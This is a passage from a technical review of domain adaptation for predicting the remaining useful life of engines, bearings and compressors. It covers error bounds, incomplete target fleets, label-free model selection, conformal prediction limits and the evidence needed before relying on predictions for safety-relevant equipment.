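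For yes-or-no questions, Ben-David and colleagues show how to combine a few labelled target examples with many source ones. Training minimises $\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S$, where the hats mark errors on the training data, and they derive the weight $\alpha$ that gives the lowest upper bound. This weight depends on the flexibility $v$ of the model family and on the total gap $A$ between the fleets, which combines half the distance, its sampling correction and $\lambda$. Once the number of target examples reaches $v/A^2$, the bound is lowest with no source data. In their example, where $v = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, this takes about 3,130 target examples.

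Each example has to be a separate machine. With a very simple model family ($v = 10$) and a gap of 0.5, the threshold is 40 failed target machines. With only 10, alongside 100 source machines, the formula gives $\alpha \approx 0.25$, so each target machine counts about 3.3 times as much as a source machine. These figures minimise a loose bound, not the error itself, and $A$ contains the unknown $\lambda$, so they are best taken as support for the general idea that failed target machines deserve extra weight and that at some point the source records do more harm than good.

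### Bounds calculated for neural networks

Researchers have mostly used these bounds to motivate algorithms and have rarely calculated them. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had evaluated its whole bound. Twenty-two of the bounds contained a term that cannot be calculated from unlabelled target data. Two of the other three used measures of model complexity that are infeasible to calculate for neural networks.

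They then calculated four bounds in a setting where theory should do well. They built a digit task and a chest X-ray task by mixing image collections, so that covariate shift and overlap held by construction and no target image was more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. All four bounds used PAC-Bayes analysis, which limits the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The complexity penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far that distribution is from one fixed in advance, called the prior.

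With an ordinary prior, all four bounds came out above 1 on both tasks, so they guaranteed nothing. Breitholtz and Johansson then trained a network for one pass on part of the source data, used it as the centre of the prior, and calculated the bounds on the rest of the data. This made some of the bounds informative. The tightest contains a term that needs target labels, which they supplied for the purpose of analysis. Close behind came a bound based on importance weighting, which needs no target labels if the two assumptions hold:

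$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\varepsilon_S^{\,w}] + \beta_\infty\,\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,n}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon_S^{\,w}$ is the weighted source error, $\beta_\infty$ is the largest weight, $n$ is the number of source examples and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose.

The formula shows why a success with images may not carry over to machines. In the best case, the weighted source error and the KL are both zero. Even then, at 95% confidence and with a largest weight of 11, the bound on the target error is 66% with 100 engines, compared with less than 0.1% with 100,000 images.

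The calculations also have limits. Breitholtz and Johansson treated the weights as exactly known, whereas an engineer would have to estimate them. The guarantee covers a network drawn at random from a distribution of networks, not the single network an airline would install. The bounds were no use for deciding when to stop training, because they were generally not lowest at the point where the target error was lowest. The study also trained its networks on source data without feature alignment, because covariate shift may not hold in learned features, so even the informative results do not apply to the adapted predictors in the turbofan and bearing experiments.

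Le and Nguyen's 2026 theorem for RUL does not fill this gap either, because it assumes that the units in service come from the same fleet as the training units. It addresses the error from training on too few engines, whereas the joint error concerns training on engines that differ from those in service.

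## Adapting to machines that have not yet failed

An operator with a new fleet knows, before looking at any sensor data, that its machines are younger than those in the source fleet. Source records run to failure, but target records stop at today's date, and most come from machines that are still healthy. In most adaptation experiments, researchers have avoided this difference by taking benchmark records that ran to failure and withholding the RUL values to make the data unlabelled.

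### Complete records contain their labels

If a record ends with the flight on which the engine failed, anyone can work out the RUL at every earlier flight by counting back from the end, which is how researchers calculate the C-MAPSS training labels. In the 2019 experiments by de Oliveira da Costa and colleagues, the target-only models trained on the same records as the adapted models, but with these labels included. An airline that owned the records could have trained the target-only models, which had an average RMSE of 16.3 cycles, and would have had no reason to use adaptation, which had an RMSE of 37.0.

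The adapted networks did not count back like this, because they received windows in random order and no record lengths. They still benefited from complete target records, which, unlike data from a fleet in service, contain the same mix of new, half-worn and failing machines as the source records. The two sets of features should therefore have similar distributions, and training them to match does little harm.

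The other experiments had the same advantage. Nejjar and colleagues hid the RUL of the target engines but trained on all the data from those engines. Liu and Gryllias took their target bearings from XJTU-SY, where every bearing ran to failure, and Choo and colleagues used complete records from both domains. Hou, Ragab and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Domain Adaptation for Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Incomplete Degradation*, note that adaptation methods typically assume complete target records. Shu, Zhang and colleagues, in *RUL Prediction With Cross-Domain Adaptation Based on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, also list incomplete target records as one of the main obstacles to transfer.

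### Matching a whole life with part of one

Suppose all engines in both fleets last 200 flights. The share of life used, $d$, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the source windows, but only from 0 to 0.6 in the target windows, because no target engine has run further. Let the network's feature be $d$ itself. The formula $\text{RUL} = 200(1-d)$ is then exactly right for both fleets, so no adaptation is needed.

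A domain classifier can still tell the fleets apart better than chance. Any window with $d$ above 0.6 must come from the source. If both fleets supply equally many windows, a window with $d$ below 0.6 has a probability of 0.625 of coming from the target. The best classifier has an average loss of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so adversarial training keeps changing features that were already correct.

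If the extractor can distinguish the target engines, for instance by a sensor offset, it can defeat the classifier by stretching their range from 0–0.6 to 0–1. A separate extractor trained for the target can do the same.

| Share of life used | Feature after alignment | Predicted RUL | True RUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 80 |

The network now predicts immediate failure for engines with 80 flights left. On average it underestimates RUL by 40 flights, which equals the difference between the fleets' mean RULs. This is also the smallest combined error possible under the lower bound for fleets with different RUL mixes. The source error is still zero, so testing on source data would not reveal the problem.

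An extractor that treats both fleets alike cannot stretch only one of them. It can still match them perfectly by folding the last 40% of life back over the first 60%, so that a failing engine gets the same feature as a new one. Of the source windows with that feature, 60% come from new engines with 200 flights left and 40% from engines with none, so a regressor trained on squared error predicts 120 flights for all of them. This mistake is much more dangerous but easier to notice, because the RMSE on the source would be 57 flights, almost the same as for a constant prediction. Real training has to balance the RUL loss against the alignment loss, so it would probably stop short of this extreme.

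Adaptation is harder in a real fleet than in this example. If the engines' current ages are spread evenly between 0 and 60% of life, every engine has flown its early flights but few have reached the later ones. The mean of $d$ over the target windows drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and the average underestimate from stretching rises to 60 flights. Operators also tend to remove the machines that look worst, so the missing data may cover the fastest wear.

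### Leaving out the source's late life

One remedy is to align the source and target only at the stages of wear for which the target has data. In *Partial Domain Adaptation in Remaining Useful Life Prediction With Incomplete Target Data*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that only data from the early part of the target machines' wear is available. They train against a domain classifier, but weight the source windows so that machines are aligned at similar levels of wear and source windows with no counterpart in the target data are excluded as outliers. They tested the method on run-to-failure experiments and judged it well suited to practical transfers. Hou and colleagues object that it was designed for bearings and does not transfer well to aircraft engines.

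In the example, the right weights are 1.67 for source windows with $d$ up to 0.6 and zero for the rest. The weighted source then has the same distribution as the target, so the classifier can do no better than chance and alignment leaves the feature $d$ unchanged. Only the alignment term needs these weights, so the regressor can still learn about the last 40% of life from the complete source records.

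To set the weights, engineers need to know how much of their lives the target engines have used, which is very close to what they want the model to predict. Suppose engines last 200 flights and the engineers cut the source data at 60% of life, but the oldest target engines have used 80%. Alignment then compresses the target's range to match the source's, and the model predicts 80 remaining flights for an engine that has 40. If the oldest target engines have used only 40%, the model again predicts 80 flights for them, but they have 120 left.

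Software can estimate the weights by finding source windows that resemble target windows. This is reliable only if similar features already indicate similar wear in both fleets, which is the condition adaptation is supposed to create. An inspector could check this independently by measuring wear directly on some target machines at a scheduled inspection and comparing it with the wear of source machines that have the same features. This would test the match only up to the time of inspection, and testing whether the rest of life also follows the source would require target machines that are further into their lives.

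### Aligning stage by stage

Hou and colleagues call their own method EviAdapt. It divides life into stages and aligns each stage separately:

1. Train an extractor and a regressor on the source. For each of two quantiles, the 25th and 75th percentiles, the regressor outputs a predicted value $\gamma$ and three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe how uncertain the prediction is. The predicted RUL is the average of the two $\gamma$ values.
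2. Divide the source records at 33% and 85% of life into sluggish, moderate and accelerated wear. Hou and colleagues chose these boundaries by looking at a health index that combines the main sensors.
3. Use the source model to predict RUL for the target windows, and divide those windows into two stages, with the boundary at 70%.
4. Train a second extractor for the target so that the uncertainty values in each target stage resemble those in the corresponding source stage.

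The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}\left[k\big((\nu_S,\alpha_S,\beta_S)_n,\,(\nu_T,\alpha_T,\beta_T)_n\big)\right]$$

where $k$ is a kernel that measures similarity and $n$ is the stage. The source's accelerated stage plays no part, so the method avoids pulling target windows towards failing machines. The reason for matching uncertainty instead of features is that machines in the same stage may still wear in different ways. The loss has weaknesses, though. It contains only the cross-fleet term of the MMD, so nothing in it stops all the target windows in a stage from getting the same uncertainty. It also leaves out $\gamma$, the prediction itself.

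The stages assigned to the target windows are also uncertain. The source model that sorts the windows had an average RMSE of 55 cycles on the C-MAPSS targets, worse than a constant prediction. The 70% boundary was set by trial. If it means 70% of the recorded life, and the record covers 60% of the whole life, the boundary falls at 42% of the whole life, compared with 33% on the source. For a fleet that had used only 40% of its life, the boundary matching the source would be at 83% of the record, but calculating that requires knowing how long the machines will last.

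### Experiments with the last 40% removed

To imitate a fleet in service, Hou and colleagues deleted the last 40% of every target training record and left the test data complete. An average FD001 training engine lasts 206 flights, so this removes the last 82. With labels capped at 125, the remaining windows have RUL labels between 82 and 125, and about two-thirds of the remaining flights are at the cap. The network therefore adapts without target data from engines close enough to failure to worry a maintenance planner.

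The table gives errors averaged over all source–target pairs. For the third data set, PHM2010, which records the wear of cutting tools, the models predict wear depth instead of RUL.

| Method | C-MAPSS (12 pairs) | N-CMAPSS (6 pairs) | Tool wear (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 50.5 | 29.3 | 0.237 |
| Deep CORAL | 38.7 | 18.0 | 0.160 |
| CADA | 43.1 | 14.2 | 0.237 |
| ConsDANN | 26.5 | 13.2 | 0.142 |
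| EviAdapt | 25.0 | 9.0 | 0.139 |

CADA had the lowest average error on C-MAPSS in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, at 21.9 cycles. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, its error was twice as large and no better than that of a constant prediction. The missing late-life data can't explain all of this increase, because the source-only error was also higher, at 50.5 cycles against 36.4, and a source-only model does not train on target records. Some of the difference must come from the networks and their settings. The relative gains are slightly more informative, with CADA cutting the source-only error by 40% in the earlier comparison and by 15% in the later one. Hou and colleagues do not report results for the same networks with complete target records, so the effect of the missing data alone is still unknown.

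ConsDANN was also designed for incomplete targets, and its consistency term is meant to limit the harm from missing data. EviAdapt beat it on eight of the twelve C-MAPSS pairs, but by only 1.5 cycles on average, and the results are averages of five runs with no measure of spread. EviAdapt's lead on N-CMAPSS is much larger, about 30%, but the test sets there are very small.

Stage-wise alignment accounts for a modest part of EviAdapt's improvement over the conventional methods. When Hou and colleagues aligned features over the whole data set, the average error on C-MAPSS was 29.6 cycles. Aligning uncertainty over the whole data set gave 27.7, and aligning it stage by stage gave 25.0. The last change helped on nine of the twelve pairs and cut the average NASA score from 9,264 to 3,238, so it seems to have removed some very large errors. But the version without stages or uncertainty was already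 nine cycles better than Deep CORAL, which also aligns features over the whole data set. Most of the improvement therefore comes from another part of the design, which the experiment does not identify.

The tool-wear experiment is the hardest test of the unseen end of life, because Hou and colleagues adapted the methods to the first 60% of a tool's cuts and scored them only on the remaining 40%. EviAdapt's lead over ConsDANN shrank to 2%, and EviAdapt had the lowest error on three of the six pairs. CADA's errors matched the source-only errors to three decimal places on all six. The experiment used only three tools, so it is weak evidence either way.

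EviAdapt assumes that a correction learned on lightly worn machines still holds when they are close to failure. That is plausible if the sensor offset is constant, but doubtful if the sensor responds differently to heavy wear. The C-MAPSS results could help test this, because the test engines' records end at many different points before failure. Hou and colleagues give only one average per pair. Separate errors for engines with fewer than 30 cycles left would show whether the correction lasts.

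### Methods that expect a final stage

Other stage-based methods need target machines that have reached the end of life. One is TACDA, which Hou, Ragab and colleagues (2025) present in *Target-specific Adaptation and Consistent Degradation Alignment for Cross-Domain Remaining Useful Life Prediction*. It is designed to keep the course of wear consistent across fleets. It first aligns all the data by training against a domain classifier, while a decoder reconstructs the target windows from their features to preserve target-specific information. It then sorts each fleet's windows into sluggish, accelerated and terminal wear, and aligns the fleets again one stage at a time.

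On a censored fleet, the sorting step would still produce three groups. The most worn target windows would form the "terminal" group, even if those machines had half their lives left, and training would align them with source machines about to fail. Wang and colleagues describe a similar method that assumes every machine passes from health through initial wear to severe wear. This order may well be the same for all machines, but an operator also needs to know that the target has reached the last stage.

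The sampling method of Choo and colleagues has a related problem, because it divides the source into as many stages as it finds on the target. Suppose a complete source life has three stages and the target has gone through only two. The method would also divide the source into two stages, the second of which runs to failure. Every batch from that stage would then compare moderately worn target machines with a group that includes failing source machines, which is the mismatch the method was meant to prevent.

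Choo and colleagues score a health indicator from 0 to 1, weighting steady movement in one direction at 40%, correlation with time at 30% and smoothness at 30%. On complete records, synchronised sampling raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.74 for three records from military cooling compressors, and from 0.66 to 0.76 for six XJTU-SY bearings. An indicator that only tracked elapsed time would also score very well, and the gains don't show whether the method works on censored machines. To use it on a fleet in service, engineers would have to cut the source records at the wear level the target has reached, which again requires knowing that level.

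Zhang and colleagues extended each compressor's own early trend to a failure level taken from the training units, without using stages. This method also makes assumptions about the part of the compressor's life not yet seen, since it takes wear to continue in a straight line and the failure level to match that of the training units. However, engineers can state these assumptions in physical units and compare them with each removed compressor.

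Hou and colleagues stopped every target engine's record at the same share of its life, so anyone who knew the rule could have calculated the labels. With a 60% cutoff, for example, an engine with 120 recorded flights has 80 left. A better experiment would take a fleet whose machines have since failed, cut all its records at one past date, adapt the network to the data available then, and compare its predictions with the later failures. The C-MAPSS test sets already allow something close to this. A network could adapt to the 100 censored test records of FD001 and then predict how long each of those engines had left.

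## Checking an adapted model without failure labels

Engineers adapting a network to a fleet in service usually train many candidates, which differ in the weight of the alignment term, the learning rates, the network size and when training stopped. Researchers can pick the best candidate using failure times they withheld during adaptation, but an operator whose machines are still running has to choose by some other score and then decide how far to trust the chosen network's predictions.

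### Choosing the settings

In 2019, de Oliveira da Costa and colleagues chose their model's settings without target RUL values by taking those with the lowest RMSE on source engines. They had noticed that results were better when the source error was low and the domain classifier was right about as often as a random guess. The ranges they considered allow about 2.6 million combinations of settings. They tried all 18 combinations of optimiser and learning rates and adjusted the other settings by hand.

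These two signs of a good network can conflict. Suppose one candidate has a source RMSE of 14 cycles and a classifier accuracy of 60%, and another has 16 cycles and 52%. The first is better by source error and the second by classifier accuracy, but either could have the lower target error. Choosing by source error alone usually leads to weak alignment, because a network with no alignment term only has to fit the source data. The predictions can also be badly wrong when both signs are perfect, as with the fleets that last 1,000 and 500 hours.

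The paper does not explain how the team knew that results were better. If they compared errors on target engines, then target failures shaped the rule, even if nobody consulted them when applying it. The rule may also have missed better settings for the transfer from FD004 to FD002. The team took the successful runs on that transfer as a sign that such settings may exist.

Nejjar and colleagues searched for settings only on the transfer from short to long flights, which has the largest gap, and reused the selected settings on the other two transfers. They do not state what score they used to rank the settings, so we cannot establish whether target RUL values guided the search. The alignment weight selected for the single domain classifier weakly suggests that they used something other than source error. It was 0.3, from a choice of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, whereas ranking by source error would usually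 select the smallest.

If target labels did guide the search, the errors for transfer from short to long flights are too optimistic. The errors from medium to long flights are also too optimistic, because they are measured on the same five long-flight engines. Only the transfer from short to medium flights would be a clean test, and the phase-wise method had the lowest error on it.

Reusing settings can also fail outright. The learning rate and momentum that worked best for adaptive batch normalisation from short to long flights did not converge when adapting from medium to long flights, so the team used the second-best pair.

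### Scores that need no target labels

Ragab, Eldele and colleagues (2022), in *ADATIME*, measured how much accuracy engineers lose by choosing settings without labels. Their tasks are classification, and one data set consists of bearing vibration under four operating conditions, with the type of fault as the class. They trained each of 11 adaptation methods with 100 random combinations of settings and picked a winner by each of four scores:

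- the loss on held-out source windows
- deep embedded validation (DEV), a reweighted source loss
- the loss on five labelled target windows per class
- the loss on a large labelled target set, which is unavailable in practice and serves as a reference

DEV trains a small classifier to tell source features from target features, and uses its output to give each held-out source window a weight that approximates the density ratio $p_T/p_S$. The score is

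$$\bar L + \eta\,(\bar W - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(L,W)}{\text{Var}(W)}$$

where $L$ stands for the weighted losses, $W$ for the weights and the bars for averages. Correct weights average 1 in the long run. A sample average of 1.2 therefore means that the sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted windows, and the second term corrects for it. If the average weighted loss is 15 and $\eta$ is −10, the score is $15 - 10 \times 0.2 = 13$. The same calculation would work with RUL errors.

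The table shows macro F1 on the bearing faults, an accuracy measure that counts each class equally and has a maximum of 100. DSAN aligns each class separately, CDAN makes its domain classifier depend on the predicted class, and DIRT-T adds a term that rewards confident predictions.

| Score that picked the settings | Average of 11 methods | DSAN | CDAN | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source loss | 77.8 | 52.6 | 72.4 | 91.3 |
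| DEV | 81.0 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| A few target labels | 79.8 | 74.8 | 64.9 | 91.3 |
| Full target labels | 83.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

The source-only model scored 72.5. Adaptation improved this by an average of 11.3 points with settings chosen using full target labels, 8.5 points using DEV, and 5.3 points using source loss, so choosing by source loss lost about half of the 11.3-point gain. For DSAN, choosing by source loss produced a network 20 points worse than no adaptation, although the method could reach 81.7.

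No label-free score was best on every data set. DEV did better than source loss on the bearing faults and on one set of human-activity recordings, but worse on the other three data sets. Ragab and colleagues found DEV unstable when data were scarce, as they usually are for failed machines. They also checked how the eleven original papers had chosen their settings. Their table shows that six used target labels and three did not say how they chose, though their text counts only five that used target labels.

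In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared label-free scores on images, text, biomedical signals and tables, mostly using methods simpler than neural networks. They report that models chosen with these scores were clearly less accurate than models chosen with target labels. Their accuracy figures for the label-free scores are slightly too high, because they picked the best score for each method by its average accuracy on labelled target data.

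Several of the tested scores measure a classifier's confidence, so they do not carry over directly to a network that outputs a single RUL, but *circular validation* does. Engineers adapt a model from source to target and use it to predict the target's RUL values. They then treat those predictions as labels, adapt back to the source, and compare the resulting predictions with the true source values.

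The network predicts $1000(1-d)$ for both the 1,000-hour and the 500-hour fleets. Adapting back from those predictions gives $1000(1-d)$ again, which matches the source labels exactly. Circular validation would therefore give a perfect score to a network that overestimates the target's RUL by 250 hours on average.

Two recent benchmarks of time-series adaptation use labels from other transfers to choose settings. *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) covers targets that may contain classes missing from the source, and it uses labels because label-free scores fail to assess a model when new classes appear. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) follows a similar protocol, running 20 trials to choose settings on three to five labelled transfers and then reporting results on ten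 others.

An engine maker could do something similar with older fleets whose engines have already failed. It could hide the failure times of one fleet, adapt a model to it from another fleet, and then use the settings that gave the lowest error for the new fleet. This is probably the best option, but it assumes that the new transfer resembles the old ones. It may not, since adaptive batch normalisation failed in the transfer from medium to long flights.

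Image researchers still often use target labels to select models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chose its own model without labels, but the competing results it cites come from the models with the highest target accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), picking settings by accuracy on the original, unshifted images often beat more elaborate label-free scores. That works when models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the shifted data. This relation does not hold for DSAN on the bearings.

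All these experiments concern classification, so the size of the loss for RUL is unknown.

### From past errors to a lower limit

Even a well-chosen network needs a margin of error. *Conformal prediction* derives one from the network's errors on failed units that it did not train on, and it works with any network. For safety, a lower limit on the RUL is the most useful output, and engineers can calculate it as follows:

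1. They divide the failed units into a training group and a calibration group, keeping each unit whole.
2. They train the network on the training group and then leave it unchanged.
3. For each of the $n$ calibration units, they record one score $S_i$, the largest overestimate that the network made at any time in that unit's life.
4. They sort the scores and take $q$, the score of rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate they accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
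5. For a new unit, they subtract $q$ from every prediction.

If $q$ is 42 flights and the network predicts 100, the lower limit is 58 flights.

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration units and the new unit are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. Twenty engines drawn at random from one fleet meet this condition, but it fails if the nineteen calibration engines fly short flights and the new engine flies long ones.

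Under exchangeability, the new unit's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It is therefore at most the $k$-th smallest calibration score with a probability of at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. This bound holds regardless of the network's accuracy or the distribution of its errors, but a bad network has a large $q$, which makes its limits too low to be useful.

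### Nineteen units for 95%

The rank $k$ cannot exceed the number of calibration units, so

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A 95% limit needs at least 19 calibration units. With 18, the rank is $19 \times 0.95 = 18.05$, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The method then sets $q$ to infinity, so the lower limit on the RUL is zero.

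The 18 complete compressor records of Zhang and colleagues are therefore one too few for a 95% limit. They would support a limit at $18/19$, or 94.7%, but only if no record went into training. If two records train the network, the remaining 16 support 94.1%. A 99% limit needs 99 units.

Nineteen units is a bare minimum, because the 95% is an average over all the groups of 19 that engineers might have drawn. With exactly 19, $q$ is the largest overestimate among them. If all 19 scores lie below the fleet's 90th percentile, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, the limit holds for fewer than 90% of new units. Engineers need 59 units to be 95% confident that the limit holds for at least 95% of units, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

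Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, applied the method to the turbofan data. Their score is the absolute error of a prediction, so $q$ is the margin on each side of it. A fixed margin suits RUL poorly because predictions become more accurate near failure, and a margin of 30 flights is sensible at 100 flights from failure but useless at 10. They tested two remedies for this problem.

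One remedy is to train a second model to predict the size of the error, $\sigma(x)$, and divide each score by it. If $q$ is 2, a predicted error of 15 flights gives a margin of 30 and a predicted error of 3 gives a margin of 6. In *conformalised quantile regression*, the network instead predicts a low and a high percentile of the RUL. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of that range, and is negative if the value falls inside. For a predicted range of 40 to 80 flights, a true RUL of 90 scores 10 and a true RUL of 60 scores −20. If $q$ is 5, every range widens by 5 flights at each end.

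Javanmardi and Hüllermeier calibrated on a tenth of the training data, about ten engines on FD001, and kept each engine's windows in one group. They then ranked the errors of all the roughly 2,000 windows together. But windows from the same engine are not independent observations, and a test window from an engine the network has never seen is not exchangeable with windows from those ten engines. The published coverage levels, from 75% to 90%, are therefore measured rather than guaranteed.

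Over 15 random splits, quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals on average. A version that weights calibration windows by their age gave the highest coverage. In this version, an error made 100 flights earlier or later in life counts 0.37 times as much as one made at the same age. The weighting allows for errors that change with age but not for a different kind of machine, and every test used engines from the same C-MAPSS set as the calibration engines.

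### Reweighting the calibration units

If the new fleet differs from the source only by covariate shift, engineers can repair the method with the density-ratio weights described earlier. They give each calibration unit its weight $w(x_i)$ and count the new unit too. The share of the total that belongs to calibration unit $i$ is

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_{\text{new}}) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)}$$

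Engineers assign the new unit's share to an infinite score. They then add up the shares in order of increasing score, and $q$ is the score at which the total reaches 95%.

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration engines flew in a hot climate, and half the engines in the new fleet do. Each hot-climate engine gets a weight of 5 and each other engine 0.56. For a new engine in the hot climate, the weights add up to $50 + 50 + 5 = 105$. The calibration engines account for $100/105$ of the total, or 95.2%, so the cumulative weight reaches 95% only at the largest score. The lower limit therefore depends on the worst overestimate among the 100 engines, as it would with 19 or 20 engines and no shift. With 20 calibration engines, two of them from the hot climate, the calibration engines would account for only 80%, and the 95% lower limit would be zero.

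The method fails under conditional shift because the weights only change how much each source error counts. In the earlier example of fleets with lives of 1,000 and 500 hours, if the network's largest overestimate on the source units is 50 hours, no weighting can make $q$ larger than 50 unless it makes $q$ infinite. Even with $q = 50$, the lower limit on the target is $1000(1-d) - 50$ hours, while the true RUL is $500(1-d)$. The nominal 95% limit is therefore too high for the first 90% of every machine's life.

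Engineers cannot check beforehand which kind of shift they have. Breitholtz and Johansson state that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically". Calibrating on failed target units avoids the problem, but a 95% limit again requires at least 19 of them.

### What the compressor intervals covered

Few studies measure how often prediction intervals contain the true value on machines unlike the training machines. In the compressor study, Zhang and colleagues did so for three compressors, using the 95% intervals from a Gaussian process, which outputs a normal distribution for each prediction. The intervals contained the true value in 93.2% of the windows for the compressor from the same aircraft but another position, 97.1% for the one from another aircraft in a matching position, and 94.8% for the one that differed in both. The researchers conclude that a maintenance planner can rely on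 the intervals and remove a compressor when the lower end crosses a safety threshold.

These percentages are close to 95%, but each describes overlapping windows from a single compressor. Even complete coverage on all three compressors would be consistent with coverage failures on up to 63% of new units.

None of the three met the whole-life standard that a planner needs, because each had some windows outside the interval. On the 9,665-hour compressor, the 6.8% of windows outside it amount to about 660 flight hours if the windows are evenly spaced. The harm depends on when these misses happened and on whether the true RUL was above or below the interval. If it was above, some useful life would be wasted, but if it was below, the compressor would reach its end of life before the planner's threshold triggered a removal. The published percentages combine the two kinds of miss.

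Wide intervals also make coverage easy to achieve. On the 9,665-hour compressor, the Gaussian process had an RMSE of 1,723 hours. If its errors were roughly normal, an interval that contained 95% of them would extend about 3,400 hours either side of the prediction, or a third of the compressor's life. For the compressor with the matching position, it would extend about 350 hours. Zhang and colleagues report that the intervals narrow towards the end of life, when planners need them, but give no widths in the text.

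Converting to hours with the true lifetime is also a problem, because an operator has only the estimate, which was 21% too high for the compressor that lasted 9,665 hours. Suppose the interval for remaining life runs from 30% to 70% of the lifetime and the true value is 35%, or 3,380 hours. With the true lifetime, the lower end is 2,900 hours and the interval contains the true value. With the estimated lifetime, the lower end is 3,510 hours, which is more than the compressor has left. The published coverage still counts this window as a success.

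The study reports errors but not coverage for the leave-one-out test. Coverage would have been more informative there, since that test has 18 units, including the four on which the method had errors of 877 hours or more.

### Alarms for unfamiliar readings

A detector of unfamiliar data compares a machine's readings with those in the training set and raises an alarm if they are too different. It may measure the distance from a new window to the most similar source windows. An autoencoder, trained to reproduce source windows, can serve the same purpose, because it usually reproduces strange ones badly. The variance of a Gaussian process works as a detector too:

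$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\left[K + \sigma_n^2 I\right]^{-1} k(X,x)$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, $X$ holds the training inputs, $K$ holds their similarities to one another, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The second term is large near the training inputs, which keeps the variance small, and it vanishes far from them, where the interval reaches its maximum width.

As in conformal prediction, engineers can compute one strangeness score for each of $n$ failed source units and raise an alarm if a new unit's score is higher than all of them. If the new unit comes from the same fleet, the chance of a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$, or 5% with 19 source units.

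Such a detector would catch the sensor that reads 30 higher in another operating condition, an altitude that never occurred in the source records, or a new fault that produces readings outside the usual range. An alarm means the prediction lacks support from the data, though it may still be right.

The detector has to work on the original sensor data, or on data normalised with fixed source statistics, because feature alignment removes the differences the detector is supposed to find. If the target machines wear twice as fast, for example, a detector can find the steeper slope in the raw windows, but not in the aligned features if the extractor has discarded it.

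Some harmful changes stay within the range seen in training. A detector that checks one reading at a time would miss most of the effect of the small sensor offset in the earlier example. For compressors, a check on running time would have raised an alarm once a unit passed 6,900 hours, the longest life in the training data, when the 11,300-hour compressor still had 4,400 hours left. But it would never raise an alarm for a compressor that wears out after 4,000 hours, where the danger is overestimating remaining life.

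No detector that uses only the inputs can detect a changed failure threshold, because the change affects no reading before the failure. The source and target fleets produce the same readings up to that point, so an alarm level that gives 5% false alarms on the source also gives 5% alarms on the target. This applies to the Gaussian-process variance $v(x)$, whose formula does not include the RUL labels.

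In the earlier compressor example, the surge margin starts at 20%, the failure level learned from the training units is 12% and the estimated lifetime is 10,000 hours, so after 5,000 hours the estimated remaining life is 5,000 hours. Another airline flies the same routes with the same compressors but removes them at 14%, because its aircraft need more reserve air for de-icing. Its compressors last 7,500 hours, so after 5,000 hours they have only 2,500 left. The margin at that point is 16% at both airlines and has fallen along the same line, so a detector finds no difference between them, although the second airline's maintenance manual gives the 14% limit.

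## Evidence needed to use predictions on safety-relevant equipment

The harm from an undetected overestimate, like the one for the compressors removed at a 14% surge margin, depends on what else protects the aircraft. Mechanics may still catch worn compressors during scheduled inspections, unless the airline has dropped those inspections because of the prediction.

### Three degrees of reliance

Take a pump bearing that mechanics inspect every 100 hours. Suppose damage becomes visible 200 hours before the bearing fails, and an inspection in that period always finds it. The operator can use an RUL predictor in three ways:

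- As advice, with the inspections unchanged. At least one inspection falls in the 200 hours, so mechanics find the damage even if the prediction is wrong.
- To extend the inspection interval, say to 500 hours. An inspection now falls in the 200 hours for only 40% of damaged bearings, and the other 60% depend on the prediction.
- To replace a life limit, which is a fixed age at which mechanics retire a part whatever its condition. If the part has no useful inspection, every early failure depends on the prediction.

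If the operator accepts one missed failure per 100 damaged bearings, the zero-failure calculation from the earlier section gives the number of failed bearings needed to support that rate in a test with no misses.

| Use | Damaged bearings that only the prediction can catch | Failed bearings needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0% | 0 |
| Inspection every 500 hours | 60% | about 180 |
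| No inspection or life limit | 100% | about 300 |

These figures are too low for the last step, because engineers mostly set life limits for parts whose failure would be disastrous. If only one miss in a thousand is acceptable, the test needs about 3,000 failed parts, as calculated earlier.

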